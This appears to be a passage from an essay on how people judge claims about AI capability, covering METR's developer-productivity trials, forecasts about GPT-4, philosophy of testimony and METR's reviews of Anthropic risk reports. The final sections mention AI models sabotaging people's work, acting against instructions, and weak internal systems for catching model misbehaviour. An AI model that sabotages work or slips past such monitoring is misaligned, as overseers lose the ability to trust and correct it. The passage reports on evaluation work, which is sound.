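Long experience doesn't always correct a false impression. In the first half of 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The programmers worked on established projects they had known for five years on average. They submitted 246 tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each one.

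Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had reduced their time by 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19%, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%.

The programmers were not using a secret model and had no need to impress anyone with it. They also knew their own work far better than Labenz knew dentistry. One likely reason for their mistake is that a programmer does each task only once, so never sees how long it would have taken the other way. The same problem affects any judgment of uplift, including the red team's claim that GPT-4 saved several hours of weapons research. It affects plain reports of what a model did, such as drawing a unicorn, much less, because they don't require a comparison with an imagined alternative.

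The participants' choice of tasks complicates the result. One programmer writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he did not submit tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He also left out large, open-ended jobs, where he thought AI might have helped more. If others did the same, and were thinking of all their work when they estimated their speed, their impressions may have been less wrong than they appear.

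This problem was much bigger in the follow-up. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks. The original programmers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took an estimated 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

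METR does not trust either estimate. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. One programmer completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tasks without AI. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once and could not easily say how long they had spent on each task.

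METR thinks its figures probably understate how much AI sped these programmers up, because the programmers kept their best examples of its usefulness out of the experiment. GPT-4's early testers often did the opposite and showed the public their best examples. Choosing which tasks to test can therefore hide an AI's strengths as well as exaggerate them.

METR has since been wary of similar estimates from inside AI companies. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to the company's survey of its own staff, partly because METR's research had shown that people judge such effects poorly. METR still runs its own surveys because they are cheap. METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work, but cautioned that respondents struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately.

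### People without access who underrated GPT-4

People who had not seen GPT-4 also made large mistakes, often in the opposite direction. In mid-2022, for example, Bill Gates guessed that AI was still years away from passing the AP Biology exam.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar mistake in January 2023. He gave ChatGPT a midterm from his university course, and it earned a D. He then bet that no AI would be getting As on most of his exams by January 2029. GPT-4 had finished training five months earlier. When he tried it that spring, it got an A, and then another on a newer exam that was less likely to be in its training data.

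Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a bolder claim on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He said that a model trained only on text, even "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 could easily answer a question about this, so his prediction that such a model would get it wrong failed. LeCun's defenders can still reasonably question whether GPT-4 understood the physics, arguing that his example was online by then or that a correct answer doesn't require real understanding.

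Other outsiders made good predictions. Katz and Bommarito had only older models when they forecast that AI could pass the bar exam within 18 months. In December 2022 Gary Marcus published a list of predictions about GPT-4 that proved largely right, including that it would still make things up fluently and reason unreliably. He had studied the failures of earlier models, and GPT-4 shared many of them.

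Outsiders were mostly wrong about what new abilities GPT-4 would have, but those who expected old weaknesses to continue were often right. An early tester could have corrected Caplan with a single transcript, but could have told Marcus little about GPT-4's weaknesses that he didn't already expect.

Some people still underestimated GPT-4 after they got access to it. Some outside researchers' first prompts were very plain and made the model look weaker than it was, and the red team had underrated how well it could hack.

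### Believing what one cannot check

David Hume described a similar problem in 1748. An Indian prince who had always lived in a hot climate refused to believe the first travellers who told him about frost. Hume thought that the prince, though wrong, "reasoned justly", because nothing in his experience resembled frost, and that it would take very strong testimony to persuade him. Many people who heard about GPT-4 before March 2023 were in the same position, because they had seen nothing like it.

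Philosophers disagree about how much to trust a witness initially. Hume thought we should believe testimony to the extent that experience has shown such witnesses to be reliable. His contemporary Thomas Reid thought people are right to believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to, since a child who demanded evidence for everything would never learn to speak. On Reid's view, Labenz deserved belief from the start when he reported a seven-word sentence, while on Hume's it depends on how reliable such people have been about such things. In this case both views justify much the same level of trust, because people seldom invent a transcript that others will soon be able to compare with the real model.

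Expert opinions are harder to assess, because the listener often could not judge the evidence even if it were public. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that it can be rational to believe an expert without knowing the expert's reasons, and that modern science would be impossible otherwise. No physicist can check every result their work depends on. But such trust works partly because other specialists can check the results, and until GPT-4's release hardly any specialists could check claims about it.

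Another philosopher, Alvin Goldman, asked in 2001 how a layperson can decide which experts to trust. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, what others think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their past record. Someone reading the Microsoft report in March 2023 could have used all five.

A careful reader could see that some arguments, such as the horn test, were stronger than others, such as the story about the cat. The researchers were very competent in mathematics and computing, but some of their boldest claims were about psychology. Their employer also had a large stake in OpenAI, and nobody had much of a track record in judging systems like this one.

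Goldman points out that agreement adds little when people have not reached their opinions independently. This matters for the agreement of 14 researchers, which looks like the strongest evidence. Suppose an honest expert is twice as likely to be persuaded by a model that is intelligent as by one that only seems so. If 14 such experts each ran their own tests and were all persuaded, the odds that the model is intelligent would rise by a factor of 2 to the power of 14, or more than 16,000. If they were all reacting to the same few demonstrations, the factor would stay close to 2. The Microsoft team was between these two cases, since its members did some of their own experiments but discussed them every week.

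Goldman also notes that a layperson can sometimes check a claim later without understanding how the expert arrived at it. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can look up on the day. GPT-4's release let the public check many of the early reports in this way, since any user could ask it to draw a unicorn. The release did not let them check claims about understanding, and people with early access had no better way of telling what the examples meant, though they had seen more of them.

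Readers in March 2023 therefore had good reason to believe that GPT-4 had, at least once, done what the Microsoft team described. They had much less reason to accept the team's comparisons between GPT-4 and people unless the team gave numbers for both. They could reasonably have treated the team's opinion on whether GPT-4 was intelligent as an interesting argument and made up their own minds.

### A model that nobody can test again

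Outsiders never got the chance to check some claims. OpenAI did not release GPT-4-early or the other versions that people tested in 2022. It removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT on 30 April 2025 and has since retired the March 2023 snapshot that many outside researchers used. If OpenAI has kept the old weights, it could still let someone test the 2022 model on the glass chest story. Otherwise, how that model would have responded will probably remain unknown.

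Testers' published records have lasted longer. ARC's transcript let critics see how much a researcher had helped GPT-4 with the TaskRabbit job, and Katz and colleagues' essays let Martínez question the grading. Eldan's long talks with GPT-4 about mathematics did a lot to change his mind, but they left no comparable record.

Elon Musk also used the Microsoft team's conclusion when he sued OpenAI, which he had helped to found, in California in February 2024. Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. Musk argued that GPT-4 was AGI, so the licence did not apply to it, and asked the court to rule on this. As evidence, he quoted the team's sentence about an early form of AGI in his complaint.

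Musk's lawyers used the report cleverly but read it poorly. They ignored its caveats and treated its claim as an admission by Microsoft about what the company's licence covered.

Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, before the court ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI, and filed another in federal court that August. A jury rejected his $150 billion case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in May 2026, as Tabios reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). That case was about OpenAI's move away from its original nonprofit form, so the verdict is not evidence about GPT-4's intelligence.

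### When hidden evidence made reviewers more doubtful

Seeing secret material does not always make people think better of a company or its product, though early access impressed most of the people who wrote about GPT-4. Barnes, who led ARC's tests of GPT-4, was one of three METR researchers who reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their instructions or purpose was low.

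Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of harm from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made the reviewers think that Anthropic's system for catching misbehaviour by its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

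Their job was very different from Labenz's or Bubeck's. They had a company's specific claim to check, and the hidden evidence included examples that reflected badly on it. GPT-4's early testers mostly used a chat window and followed their own curiosity. Someone who spends months trying out a model will see many impressive answers, but not the company's records of what went wrong elsewhere.

Anthropic had the right to remove any part of the review or block it altogether. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they made only minor changes in response to its comments and kept all their conclusions. A critical finding published on these terms is fairly credible, because the company had reason to dislike it and still let it through. A favourable review would be less convincing, since readers could not know whether the company had blocked an unfavourable one. The reviewers worked only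 from Anthropic's internal report, so they could miss anything the company had not written down.

METR had reached a more favourable conclusion a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic shared both the full and the redacted drafts of its report, and METR agreed with the company that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotaging people's work was very low. Access to the hidden material therefore didn't always push METR in the same direction.

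Giving evaluators more access can also leave the public able to check less of their evidence. In the autumn of 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the company gave it extensive private data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which conclusions depended on the missing evidence. It also included a table of what it could and could not discuss.

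Readers of that assessment still have to take much of it on trust, but they know roughly which parts. Even METR, which had seen the evidence, found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that Anthropic's July models had posed low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.
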